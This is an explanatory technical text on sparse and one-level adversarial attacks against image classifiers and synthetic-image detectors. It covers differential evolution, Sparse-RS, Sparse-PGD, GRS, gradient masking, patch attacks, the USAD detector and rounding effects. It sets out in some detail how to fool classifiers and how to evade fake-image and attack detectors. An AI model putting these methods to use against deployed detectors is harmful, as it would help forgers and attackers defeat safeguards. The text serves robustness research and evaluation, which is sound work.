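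A change to 0.1% of the picture can spread as it passes through these convolutional networks, because each layer slides small filters across the output of the layer before. In the first layer of the all-convolutional network, the filters cover 3 by 3 pixels, so a pixel away from the edge falls within nine overlapping patches. The layer has 96 filters, so changing that pixel can alter 9 × 96 = 864 values. After the second layer, it can alter 25 × 96 = 2,400. By the seventh layer, a single value's receptive field, the patch of the original picture that can affect it, can be 27 by 27 pixels, most of the 32 by 32 picture.

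This arithmetic only shows where the effect of a pixel could go. The effect might still fade, because each layer mixes in a lot of unchanged information. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, measured the effect using propagation maps. They ran the original and the altered image through the same network and compared the values at every layer. Plotting the largest difference at each position shows how far the change has spread and how strong it is.

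Even in ResNet, a much deeper design than the networks in the first experiments, the effect of changing one pixel reached the last layer. It began as a small spot and spread across the feature maps, and the differences grew until they were close to the largest values the original picture had produced in the same layer. However, a change can spread without causing an error, because harmless pixel changes pass through the same overlapping filters. A propagation map therefore shows the route the change took, but not why it favoured one wrong class over another.

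In their second test, Vargas and Su took one-pixel attacks that had fooled a network and put the same colour on a neighbouring pixel instead. Nearby pixels tended to share the weakness. If it had belonged to one exact pixel, moving the colour should usually have made the attack fail. They concluded that the vulnerability lies in receptive fields and not in individual pixels or neurons.

Overlapping receptive fields make this plausible. With 3 by 3 filters, each pixel can affect nine positions in the first layer, and two adjacent pixels share six of them. After a second such layer they share 20 of 25, and the overlap keeps growing with depth. The later layers therefore receive much the same input when a bright dot moves one pixel to the left.

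An attacker therefore doesn't always need to change one exact pixel. Clustered harmful positions are also easier for differential evolution to find, because a candidate near a harmful pixel is likely to score well too, and its children can then move closer to the best position.

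## How the worst few pixels are found and how often models fail

Su and colleagues used differential evolution to look for one, three or five harmful pixels. Later searches handle larger budgets, usually 5 to 20 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture and 20 to 200 in a photograph. With a budget of *k* pixels, the attacker's problem is:

choose up to *k* pixels, and a legal colour for each, so that the margin becomes negative

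A poor search can make a fragile network look robust, which has happened several times with few-pixel attacks.

### Why the search is hard

An image contains far too many sets of pixels to check them all. A CIFAR-10 picture has about 3 × 10²³ sets of ten pixels and 5 × 10⁴¹ sets of twenty. For 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph, the number of sets has 171 digits. These counts don't include the possible colours for each pixel.

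Attacks that change every channel value slightly also have a huge number of options, but they can follow the gradient in small steps. This works badly with a pixel budget, partly because the set of allowed changes is non-convex, meaning that the average of two allowed changes may not be allowed. If the limit is ten pixels, for example, the average of two ten-pixel changes may alter twenty. After a gradient step across the whole picture, the program has to undo most of the step to get back to *k* pixels, and the remainder may no longer help. Zhong and Liu (2024) report in *Sparse-PGD* that this correction often pushes the search well away from the direction of the gradient.

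The gradient is also a poor guide to replacing a whole pixel. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested this by pausing searches partway through, trying the addition of single pixels, and comparing the predicted change in the margin with the true one. On nine CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist attacks, the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. On five ImageNet networks it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04. For one of these, a ResNet-50, the most promising 0.1% of pixels were predicted to lower the margin by 0.079 on average, but adding them raised it by 0.053. The network's response was also least linear at the pixels with the largest gradients.

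### Minimum-count methods

Some attacks set no limit in advance on the number of pixels changed. They search for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image, and a tester then checks whether that change alters at most *k* pixels.

SparseFool, from 2018, treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the image and looks for a change that crosses it while keeping the sum of the absolute changes small. If the boundary were flat, the smallest total change that crosses it would come from making large changes to the few channel values with the steepest gradients. Real boundaries curve, so the planned change may not cross them. In Zhong and Liu's tests with 20 pixels, SparseFool left an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 17.5% robust accuracy, while stronger attacks left it with 0.0%.

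σ-zero, the attack by Cinà and colleagues, replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation. A gradient method can't use the exact count, because it stays the same while a change shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01 and only drops when the change reaches zero. Heshmati and colleagues use one such approximation in their own attack:

approximate count = sum over all values of 1 − exp(−change² / 2σ²)

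With σ set to 0.1, a change of 0.5 counts as almost exactly 1, a change of 0.1 as 0.39 and a change of 0.01 as 0.005. The sum therefore falls as a change shrinks towards zero, so the program can measure its progress. Lowering σ brings the sum closer to the true count.

On the nine RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10, σ-zero failed on 19% to 37% of pictures with a budget of 20 pixels, several times as many as the best attacks. The comparison is a little unfair because σ-zero minimises the number of changed channel values, not pixels, and isn't given the pixel budget. It did much better on photographs, reducing the robust accuracy of two robust ResNet-50s to 8.1% and 6.9% at 50 pixels, within about a point of the strongest attacks.

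### Random search

Sparse-RS needs no gradients. It keeps a current set of *k* pixels with their colours and tries to improve it:

1. The program removes a few pixels from the set at random and restores their original colours.
2. It adds the same number of new pixels, also at random, and sets each of their channel values to either 0 or 255. This gives eight possible colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta.
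3. It runs the network on the result and keeps the swap only if the loss, a score such as the margin that the attacker wants to lower, has fallen.

The program swaps fewer pixels at once as the search goes on. Against a robust network with a budget of 20 pixels, it starts by swapping 16 at once and ends by swapping one.

Extreme colours make sense because they allow the largest change in each channel, and trying only eight of them saves a lot of time. The program never accepts a worse set, so a bad guess wastes only one run of the network. But it has no information about which pixels are promising, so most of its guesses in a large photograph fail.

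### Gradient search with a mask

Projected gradient descent is an attack that takes repeated steps and was designed for small changes. Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD adapts it to a limit on how many pixels can change. It splits the perturbation into a colour change for every pixel and a mask of ones and zeros that applies the colour change to only *k* pixels.

The colours are easy to improve because each channel value only has to stay within the legal range. The mask is harder because each pixel is either on or off. Sparse-PGD therefore gives every pixel an adjustable score and switches on the *k* pixels with the highest scores. At each step, it uses the gradient to adjust both the scores and the colours. If the selected pixels stay the same for three steps in a row without success, it draws new random scores.

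One version, called projected, updates the colours of only the selected pixels, which refines the current set. The other, called unprojected, updates colours across the whole picture, so a pixel may already have a useful colour when its score rises enough to select it. Zhong and Liu found that each version causes some misclassifications that the other does not.

Sparse-PGD moves to every new candidate, even if the candidate is worse than the last one. It therefore reaches a harmful set of pixels quickly when the gradient is informative, but can keep moving to worse sets when the gradient is wrong. In Zhong and Liu's tests on ordinary networks, it beat Sparse-RS by a wide margin when both had fewer than about 1,000 steps.

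### sparse-AutoAttack

Zhong and Liu combined these methods into sparse-AutoAttack, which has become the standard test for few-pixel robustness. It runs unprojected Sparse-PGD, then projected Sparse-PGD, then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 steps each. A picture counts as broken if any of the three succeeds, and the later attacks run only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break.

A gradient step costs about as much as running the network three times, so a picture that survives everything costs the equivalent of 70,000 runs. That is expensive, but single attacks can be badly wrong. Here is what different searches left of one ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18, when all of them could change five pixels:

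| Attack | Robust accuracy left |
|---|---|
| GreedyPixel, which ranks pixels once by their gradients on the original picture | 61.1% |
| σ-zero | 26.7% |
| PGD₀, an earlier gradient method that cuts each step back to *k* pixels | 23.5% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 18.6% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 8.7% |
| Sparse-RS | 6.8% |
| Gradient-guided Random Search | 6.0% |
| sparse-AutoAttack | 5.7% |

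These figures come from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, and every row uses the same network and the same 2,000 test pictures. Testing with GreedyPixel alone would give a robust accuracy more than ten times as high as testing with sparse-AutoAttack.

### Gradient-guided Random Search

The same paper introduced Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), which uses the gradient to pick candidate pixels, as Sparse-PGD does, but keeps a change only if it actually lowers the margin, as Sparse-RS does.

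A simplified model in the paper shows why that check matters. In this model, 50 of a picture's 1,024 pixels help the attacker, who may change at most 20, and the attack succeeds once the chosen set contains 10 helpful pixels. Two searches choose pixels without knowing which ones help. One accepts every new set, and the other swaps one pixel at a time and keeps a swap only if it improves the set.

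For the search that accepts everything, the chance that any given set works is at most:

(number of ways to choose 10 of 20) × (50/1,024)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 70 million

If it starts with no helpful pixels, the search that keeps improvements needs about 300 steps to add ten, and each takes longer than the last. At first, any of its 20 pixels can be removed safely and the chance of adding a helpful one is 50 in 1,004, so the first improvement takes about 20 tries. Before the tenth improvement, only 11 of the 20 pixels are safe to remove and 41 helpful ones remain outside the set, so it takes about 45 tries.

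The comparison explains how a search can succeed quickly with useless gradients, as long as it keeps the improvements it finds. It doesn't mean that GRS is 200,000 times faster than Sparse-PGD, because real gradients usually carry some information, and the helpful pixels in a real network don't all contribute equally.

#### Choosing which pixels to add

GRS begins with *k* random pixels in random colours. For each pixel outside the set, the program works out an add score, which is the largest fall in the margin that the gradient predicts for any new colour. For each channel it is:

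- gradient negative: (size of gradient) × (1 − current value), by raising the channel to its maximum
- gradient positive: (size of gradient) × (current value), by lowering the channel to zero

For example, suppose a pixel has red 0.2, green 0.6 and blue 0.9, and the margin's gradient is −0.5 for red, +0.3 for green and +0.1 for blue. Raising red to 1 should lower the margin by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Lowering green to 0 should lower it by 0.18, and lowering blue to 0 by 0.09. These drops sum to an add score of 0.67, and the chosen colour is pure red.

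This colour is called the best corner because it is one of the eight extreme colours that Sparse-RS picks from at random. Choosing it requires only the sign of the gradient in each channel, which is easier to get right than the gradient's size. The chosen corner was the best of the eight in 26% to 36% of cases on the RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10 and in 15% to 23% of cases on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% by chance.

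#### Choosing which pixels to remove

Each pixel already in the set gets a drop score, an estimate of how much it is currently lowering the margin. If the attack has raised a pixel's red value by 0.8 and the gradient there is −0.25, the drop score is 0.2. Restoring the pixel should raise the margin by about that much, so the program tends to remove pixels with low drop scores.

On four robust ImageNet networks, the drop score ranked pixels much more reliably than the add score. Its rank correlation with the true effect was 0.63 to 0.65, against 0.06 to 0.12 for the add score. GRS therefore follows the drop ranking closely and the add ranking loosely. It draws pixels at random, with these weights:

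weight = exp(standardised score / temperature)

A standardised score is the number of standard deviations a pixel is above the average, and the temperature sets how strongly that score affects the pixel's chance of being chosen. GRS uses a temperature of 4 for additions and 1 for removals. A pixel whose add score is four standard deviations higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to enter the set. The same gap between two candidates for removal makes one about 55 times as likely to be removed.

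The attack fails more often when it follows the add ranking too closely. With a temperature of 1 for additions, it failed on 13.0% and 11.0% of pictures for two ImageNet networks, compared with 7.4% and 7.8% at a temperature of 4.

#### Avoiding repeats and checking the result

The rankings don't change until GRS accepts a swap, so it would otherwise keep trying the same few pixels. It therefore keeps a list of pixels it has recently tried to add or remove, and skips them. It clears the list when it accepts a swap or has too few untried pixels left.

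Finally, the program runs the network on the proposed picture. If the margin was 0.40 and is now 0.37, it keeps the swap, computes new scores and clears the list. If the margin is now 0.41, it goes back to the previous set, even if the gradient predicted a decrease. The search stops when the margin falls below zero or the steps run out. As in Sparse-RS, the program swaps most of the set at first and only one or two pixels near the end.

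The last check matters more than any other part of the method. When GRS accepted every proposal instead, robust accuracy rose from 6.0% to 17.5% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and from 3.3% to 27.3% on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50. The gradient made a smaller difference. In tests of an earlier version of the attack on five CIFAR-10 networks, giving new pixels random corner colours weakened the attack by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and choosing pixels at random weakened it by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

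#### How GRS compares with the ensemble

The main comparison covered 18 combinations of network and pixel budget. On 17 of them, GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of three attacks, or within one percentage point of it. GRS was significantly stronger on eight and significantly weaker on one, a CIFAR-10 network that still classified 6.4% of pictures correctly under GRS and 4.7% under the ensemble. GRS uses less than half as much computation as the full ensemble. It took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, while the ensemble's three attacks took 527 to 699.

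The experimenters tuned GRS on pictures they kept out of the final tests, which makes the results more convincing. But they were testing their own attack, so independent tests would still be useful. GRS can't simply replace the ensemble, because each breaks some pictures that the other misses. Running both on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with five pixels left 5.0% of pictures unbroken.

### How often ordinary networks fail

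The table shows how much robust accuracy was left on two ordinary networks, neither of which had any special training against attacks.

| Network | Pixels changed | Share of the image | sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 3 | 0.29% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 5 | 0.49% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 8 | 0.78% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 10 | 0.98% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
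| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 20 | 0.04% | 17.6% | 17.2% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 50 | 0.10% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 100 | 0.20% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

(The rows for three and eight pixels use 1,000 pictures and the earlier version of GRS. The other CIFAR-10 rows use 2,000 pictures, and the ImageNet rows use 1,000 photographs.)

Changing ten pixels, about 1% of a CIFAR-10 picture, made the network wrong on all but about two of 2,000 pictures. On ImageNet, where the pictures are larger, changing 100 pixels (0.2% of the image) caused errors on all but three of 1,000.

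Without any attack, ResNet-50 usually classifies about 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly. If that holds for this copy, the ensemble's 20-pixel attack made it misclassify roughly three-quarters of the photographs it had originally got right.

The attacker can do this without gradients. Sparse-RS, which uses only the network's output scores, cut the ImageNet network's accuracy to 20.0% by changing 20 pixels and to 5.3% by changing 50. But it needs to run the network up to 10,000 times per photograph, which a public service might notice or charge for.

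An attacker can also find the pixels on one network and use them on another. Zhong and Liu tried this with 20 pixels on two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, ResNet-18 and VGG11. Changes that Sparse-PGD found on one network fooled the other 40% to 57% of the time, compared with 28% to 37% for changes from Sparse-RS. Sparse-PGD's gradient search seems to find weaknesses that the two networks share, though the test covered only one pair of old designs.

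### Networks trained against other kinds of change

Adversarial training is the usual defence against deliberate attacks. During training, a program alters each batch of pictures to fool the network, and the network learns from the altered versions with their correct labels. Most researchers train against small changes spread across the picture, limiting either the largest change to any single pixel value or the Euclidean length of the whole change.

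This gives only a little protection against few-pixel attacks. When sparse-AutoAttack could change 20 pixels, or 2% of the picture, the nine RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10 classified between 4.7% and 13.7% of pictures correctly. Zhong and Liu also tested two networks trained with a limit on the sum of the absolute changes, which is closer to a limit on the number of pixels. Those networks classified about 17% correctly, but were less accurate on clean pictures, at 76% to 81%.

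Results on ImageNet are more mixed. XCiT, an image transformer trained to resist small changes, kept 46.1% at 20 pixels, 28.4% at 50 and 14.7% at 100. A robust ResNet-50 kept 19.1% at 20 pixels and 7.6% at 50. Its result at 20 pixels was only slightly better than the ordinary ResNet-50's 17.6%.

### Sparse adversarial training and misleading gradients

Networks can also be trained against few-pixel attacks themselves. An early attempt used PGD₀. In Zhong and Liu's tests, one network trained this way kept 61.1% robust accuracy against PGD₀ at 20 pixels, but only 4.5% under sparse-AutoAttack. The network had learned to resist PGD₀, which was not very good at finding harmful pixels.

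Zhong and Liu then trained networks with Sparse-PGD, using 20 steps per batch. They allowed more changed pixels in training than in testing, with 120 for the CIFAR-10 networks. They call the basic version sAT. A second version, sTRADES, uses a method designed to balance accuracy on clean pictures against robustness. The sAT network classified 84.5% of clean pictures correctly, and the sTRADES network classified 89.8% correctly.

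| Attack, 20 pixels | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 75.4% | 84.0% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| Sparse-RS | 35.2% | 61.4% |
| sparse-AutoAttack | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| GRS | 34.8% | 58.0% |

Sparse-PGD makes both networks look much more robust than they are. A random search that checked each guess fooled sAT on more than half of the images that had survived the gradient search. Both networks are still clearly more robust than the other CIFAR-10 networks, none of which classified more than about 17% of images correctly under attack at this budget.

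Researchers call this problem gradient masking, meaning that harmful changes exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. The gradient-based add score's rank correlation with the true effect was −0.24 for sAT and −0.17 for sTRADES, so the pixels that looked most promising tended to have less effect than average. The colour predicted to be best was right about as often as a random guess.

Training against a gradient attack may well be why gradients mislead so badly on the two networks trained against Sparse-PGD. A network can lower its training loss either by removing the harmful pixels' effect or by changing its gradients so that they lead the attack to the wrong pixels. Zhong and Liu instead attribute the problem to the shape of the pixel budget, which makes gradient steps unreliable on many networks. Both explanations could be true, but the budget alone doesn't explain why the problem is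 so severe on these two.

It is also unclear why GRS beats Sparse-RS on sTRADES when the gradient points the wrong way, and the paper does not explain it. Removing the list of recently tried pixels made GRS 4 points worse on this network, so GRS may do better partly because it wastes fewer guesses on pixels it has already tried.

Longer searches lower the figures further. Running the earlier version of GRS for 23,000 steps instead of 10,000 reduced sAT to 32.1% and sTRADES to 55.3%. All of these figures could still be lower, and an attack that looks for groups of pixels does much better.

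### Rows, patches and other groups

A group-sparse attack limits the number of groups of pixels it changes, where a group may be a row, a square patch or some other shape. Real damage often affects pixels in groups. For example, a sticker on a road sign covers neighbouring pixels, and a faulty sensor may lose a whole line.

Zhong and Liu adapted Sparse-PGD by scoring each possible patch position instead of each pixel. One 5 by 5 patch, about 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 picture, reduced an ordinary network's robust accuracy from 93.9% to 1.7%. Robust accuracy was 26.7% for the sTRADES network and 55.9% for a network trained on patches of that size.

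Their results for smaller patches have a consequence for the scattered-pixel tests. Two 3 by 3 patches contain at most 18 pixels, so an attacker with a budget of 20 is free to use them. A thorough search over 20 pixels should therefore do at least as much damage as a search over two such patches. In fact it did less:

| Network trained on scattered pixels | Search over scattered pixels | Search over patches |
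|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 61.7% left (20 pixels) | 46.7% left (two 3 by 3 patches, up to 18 pixels) |
| 100-class subset of ImageNet, sAT | 61.2% left (200 pixels) | 10.0% left (two 10 by 10 patches, up to 200 pixels) |

The networks appear to be the same in both columns, since their names and clean accuracies match. If so, the sTRADES network's true robust accuracy at 20 pixels is at most about 47%, well below the 58.0% from GRS, and the photograph network's at 200 pixels is at most about 10%, not 61.2%. Both scattered-pixel figures in the table come from sparse-AutoAttack, the standard test.

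The number of options probably explains much of this. A 3 by 3 patch can go in 900 positions on a CIFAR-10 picture, which gives about 400,000 pairs of positions, compared with 5 × 10⁴¹ sets of twenty pixels. Neighbouring pixels also fall within many of the same filters, so their effects may add up more easily. The networks also trained on pixels that an attack had chosen one by one, so they had probably seen few solid squares. Projected Sparse-PGD, which almost completely failed against sTRADES when it changed scattered pixels, was the strongest single attack when it changed patches. The gradients seem to mislead an attack mainly when it uses the kind of search that the network trained against.

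ATOS, an attack by Heshmati and colleagues, lets groups of pixels overlap, so the program can find a suitable shape without choosing one in advance. For example, if a four-pixel window slides along a row one pixel at a time, each changed pixel falls within four windows. Two changed pixels that are far apart affect eight windows, but two neighbours affect only five. A penalty on the number of affected windows therefore favours clustered changes.

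The ATOS attack is partly a tool for explanation, since the clusters of pixels it changes show which regions of a picture a network relies on. Heshmati and colleagues report that it succeeded on 100% of images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But ATOS has no fixed limit on how many pixels it can change, so this figure can't be compared with success rates for attacks limited to 5 or 50 pixels.

### Detecting sparse changes

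A system could also look for signs of an attack and reject the classifier's answer if it finds them. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares a whole batch of images with a reference set of clean images, using the features that the classifier computes just before its final decision.

The detector measures how widely the features of the batch spread out, because attacked images may be more or less scattered than clean ones. It also measures how each image's features move when it adds a little random noise, because attacked images often lie near a decision boundary and respond less steadily. To set the alarm threshold, it repeatedly mixes the reference images with the batch, splits them at random and recalculates the difference between the two groups. It raises the alarm if the real difference is larger than about 95% of those from the random splits, which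 keeps false alarms on clean batches to about 5%.

Zhou and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 against Sparse-PGD with 10, 20, 50 and 100 changed pixels. It caught essentially every batch of 50 attacked images. This makes sense, since extreme colours in a few places can disturb the features a lot.

But ordinary Sparse-PGD attacks only the classifier, not the detector. Zhou and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the detector, but with a different kind of change, limited to four levels per channel value. That attacker tried to increase the classifier's error and reduce the detector's signal at the same time. Detection fell from 100% to 81.8% with batches of ten images but stayed at 100% with 30 or more. Detection using the spread measurement alone fell the most, from 100% to 18.6% on batches of ten.

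These results are encouraging for the detector, but they don't show how well it would do against a few-pixel attacker who knows about it. Zhou and colleagues ran their repeated-step attacks for only five steps, whereas few-pixel attacks often run for thousands. An attacker could add the detector's signal to the loss in GRS or Sparse-RS and accept only swaps that improve the combined score. Given the history of sparse adversarial training, it seems wise to test the detector against such an attack before relying on it.

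A patient attacker might escape detection by spreading altered images across many batches. When ten images in a batch of 50 had changes of up to four levels and the rest were clean, the detector raised the alarm only 35% of the time. A single altered image among 49 clean ones would presumably be even harder to detect. The alarm also applies to the whole batch, so it doesn't identify which images were altered, and a harmless change in the incoming images, such as a new camera, could set it off.

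## What happens when only the lowest-order bit changes

An attacker limited to small changes per pixel can still shift every channel value by one level. Two early demonstrations suggested that this could be enough to change a classifier's answer.

### The panda and Inception v3

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used the fast gradient sign method to change the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph of a panda. They used a step of 0.007, which, according to their caption, matches the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image "after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers".

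The caption's 0.007 would be nearly two levels on the usual 0–1 scale, but on a scale from −1 to 1, one level is 0.0078. GoogLeNet probably used a scale about that wide, and 0.007 is probably 0.0078 truncated.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier shouldn't react to differences smaller than the precision of its input. An 8-bit file discards anything finer than one level, so two scenes that differ by less than that may produce the same file. The argument doesn't cover the panda perturbation, which at one whole level is just large enough for a file to record. But ordinary camera noise can be larger, so it's hard to see why such a small change should affect a classifier's decision.

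The panda example is a single picture, and the error rates that Goodfellow and colleagues report for whole test sets come from much larger changes. On MNIST, for example, they changed every pixel by 0.25, or about 64 levels.

Carlini and Wagner report that they could make Inception v3, a later ImageNet network, give a photograph any label they chose by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. For each of 1,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly, they searched for the smallest limit on the change to any channel value that still let them produce the wrong label. The table converts their average limits into levels.

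| Images | Easiest wrong label | Random wrong label | Hardest wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 33 levels | 41 levels | 59 levels |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3 levels | 3.3 levels | 4.8 levels |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 1.0 level | 1.5 levels | about 2.6 levels |

The ImageNet row supports a weaker claim than "any label". The attack always succeeded, but Carlini and Wagner counted a success no matter how large a change it needed. For the hardest labels, the average change was well above one level, so one level can't have been enough for every photograph and label.

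The averages still imply a high failure rate at one level. A saved image can only change by whole levels, so no successful attack can have a limit below 1. If the sizes describe saved images, an average of 1.0 (at most 1.15 before rounding) means that at least 85% of the photographs needed only one level to get some wrong label. For a random wrong label, the share was at least about a third. (These are one-level changes, not true lowest-bit flips.)

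Attacks on MNIST images needed far larger changes, partly because the pixels are nearly all black or white and a small shift in grey barely alters a pen stroke. CIFAR-10 is closer to ImageNet, but its images have only 3,072 channel values, while the photographs given to Inception v3 have 268,203. The attacker therefore has fewer small effects to add up.

Inception v3 dates from 2015 and was not trained to resist attacks. For a network that was, results at larger limits give a rough range for its accuracy at one level, because an attacker allowed to change pixels by up to eight levels can also change them by just one. Addepalli, B.S. and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020). It classified 82.7% of clean pictures correctly, and 47.0% after 1,000 gradient steps with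 a limit of eight levels. Its accuracy at one level should therefore lie between those figures, probably much nearer the higher one.

### Detectors of synthetic images

Carlini and Farid attacked programs that decide whether a picture is a real photograph or the output of an image generator. They limited both the number of pixels they changed and the size of each change.

The main target was a detector by Wang and colleagues. They took a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained it further on 720,000 pictures, half of them real and half generated by ProGAN. The detector also recognised pictures from ten generators it had never seen, and it kept working after blurring and JPEG compression, so it looked unusually robust for its kind.

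Carlini and Farid randomly sampled 10,000 synthetic images, each 224 by 224 pixels. They set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of real photographs. They then used a white-box attack to search for the smallest set of pixels they could change to make a fake pass as real, changing each channel value by at most one level.

| Share of pixels changed | Approximate number of pixels | Fakes that passed as real |
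|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | half |
| 2% | 1,000 | 71.3% |
| 4% | 2,000 | 89.7% |
| under 11% | 5,500 | nearly all |

The reverse error was harder to cause. The attack had to change just under 7% of the pixels in real photographs to make the detector call half of them fake.

Carlini and Farid also report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. The AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random fake a higher "fake" score than a random real photograph. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. When the attack could change every pixel by one level, the AUC fell from about 0.97 to 0.0005, which means the detector rated almost every altered fake as more genuine than almost every real photograph.

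A second detector, by Frank and colleagues, did no better. Because it identifies which generator made a picture, Carlini and Farid counted an attack as successful only if the detector classified a fake as real, not if it chose the wrong generator. Changing half of the pixels by one level reduced the share of ProGAN pictures it recognised from 99% to zero.

The attack also worked without access to the detector. Carlini and Farid trained a substitute, a smaller ResNet-18 with an AUC of only 0.85, and one-level changes computed against it lowered the AUC of Wang and colleagues' detector from 0.96 to 0.22. A forger could therefore severely weaken a detector using a considerably worse substitute.

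A forger who wants a fake profile picture may not need to change any bits because, as Carlini and Farid point out, they can generate new faces until one gets past the detector. If the detector catches 90% of fakes, this takes about ten attempts on average. The lowest-bit result is therefore better evidence of how the detector reaches its decisions than of how people are likely to evade it.

### Why the detector was so fragile

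Carlini and Farid compared the detector with an object classifier by measuring the Euclidean length of the changes needed to fool each. A change of length 0.02 made half of the fakes pass as real. They say reducing an ImageNet classifier to chance takes a change over 16 times as long, though later in the paper they give the ratio as roughly 10.

The comparison behind the factor of 16 may not be perfectly matched. Carlini and Farid describe the ImageNet classifier as having the same architecture and image size as the detector, and cite Carlini and Wagner. But the matching figure in that paper, an average length of 0.32, is for Inception v3, which has a different design and takes larger images. The detector is still much more fragile by either factor.

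The difference between the two tasks may explain part of the gap. An object classifier can use the outline of a dog or the shape of a bus, which a one-level change hardly affects. A detector of this kind looks for traces that the generator left in individual pixels, which may be too faint for people to see. If those traces are only a few levels strong, a one-level change can hide or imitate them.

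Carlini and Farid averaged the changes that fooled the detector on 2,000 synthetic pictures and found a regular pattern aligned with an 8 by 8 grid. JPEG compression works on blocks of that size, so they suspect that the training pictures contained a JPEG artefact, but they had not confirmed it.

If the real photographs in the training set carried a stronger JPEG grid than the fakes, the detector could have learned to treat even a faint grid as a sign of a real photograph. An attacker would then only have to add a faint grid to a fake. This would also fit the difference between the two errors, if adding a grid to a fake takes fewer changes than removing one from a photograph. The detector's threshold could also explain that difference, because moving it makes one error easier to cause and the other harder.

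### Why very small changes vanish when an image is saved

If the change of length 0.02 is spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 channel values, each value moves by about 1/76 of a level. That is too small to store, which is why Carlini and Farid's first attack did not survive being saved as a PNG.

Rounding to the nearest whole number removes any change smaller than half a level and enlarges any change between half a level and one level. This made-up example follows the three channel values of one pixel. The classifier's margin starts at +0.016, and the attack must push it below zero.

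| | Red | Green | Blue | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the margin of raising the value by one level | −0.020 | +0.015 | −0.010 | |
| Original value | 100 | 101 | 57 | +0.016 |
| Value the attack computes | 100.3 | 100.6 | 57.6 | −0.002 |
| Rounded to the nearest whole number | 100 | 101 | 58 | +0.006 |
| Fraction dropped | 100 | 100 | 57 | +0.001 |
| Rounded in the harmful direction | 101 | 100 | 58 | −0.029 |

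Before the image is saved, each of the three changes lowers the margin by 0.006, and together they cause an error. Ordinary rounding erases the changes to red and green. It enlarges the change to blue, but not enough to cause an error, so the classifier is right again. Dropping the fraction instead keeps only the change to green, and the attack still fails.

In the last row, the attacker rounds each value in whichever direction lowers the margin. No value moves by more than one level, and the attack now succeeds by a wide margin. A harmful whole-number image therefore does exist nearby, and the earlier loss of effect came from how the attacker rounded.

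The attacker needs a larger change when pixel values can only move by whole levels. Changing 500 pixels by one level gives a Euclidean length of 0.09 to 0.15, depending on how many of each pixel's channels move. That is roughly four to eight times the 0.02 that was enough before the image was saved.

### Attacks that use whole numbers

Bu and colleagues tested 20 published tools and showed how often rounding spoils an attack. They also examined the methods behind 35 papers. Of these, 34 searched among real numbers, and 29 of the 34 did nothing about rounding.

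The effect varied widely between attacks. The attack that takes repeated gradient steps of whole levels lost no successes. The success rate of the original attack by Szegedy and colleagues fell from 100% to 77%, and that of DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point across the boundary between two classes, fell from 100% to 23%. An attack that barely crosses the boundary is easy to undo, because a slight shift in a few values can put the image back on the correct side.

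A comparison using Foolbox, a popular toolkit, supports this explanation quite directly. Foolbox adds a final step to the repeated-gradient attack that moves the altered image back towards the original until it only just fools the network. Rounding undid 90% of the successful attacks with this step, compared with none in the original version.

Rounding also affects programs that search for counterexamples to a network's robustness. One such tool, MIPVerify, found counterexamples for 42% of its test images, but none of them still fooled the network after their pixel values were rounded to whole numbers. Rounding can't invalidate a correct proof of robustness, because a proof that covers every real pixel value within a limit also covers the whole numbers within it.

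Carlini and Wagner reported 100% success, counting only images they had already rounded. Their result differs from these largely because they repaired attacks that rounding had spoiled. They did this with a second search that changed one value at a time among the nearby whole numbers, and they say it never failed. Bu and colleagues got their 10% success rate from the published tool with default settings. When they tried the repair on MNIST, it recovered many of the lost successes without making the changes larger.

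The repair relies heavily on the network's gradients, so it doesn't suit an attacker who sees only outputs. Bu and colleagues therefore built a black-box attack that works only with whole numbers. The program tries a set of random perturbations and sorts them into good and bad ones. It picks a good perturbation and compares it with the bad ones at a few randomly chosen channel values. Wherever most of the bad ones have a higher number, it lowers the upper limit for that channel value before drawing the next candidate.

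The attack succeeded on close to 100% of images, but this doesn't show that a one-level change is usually enough. In the worked example, which changed the label from "flamingo" to "hook", each channel value could move by up to 20 levels.

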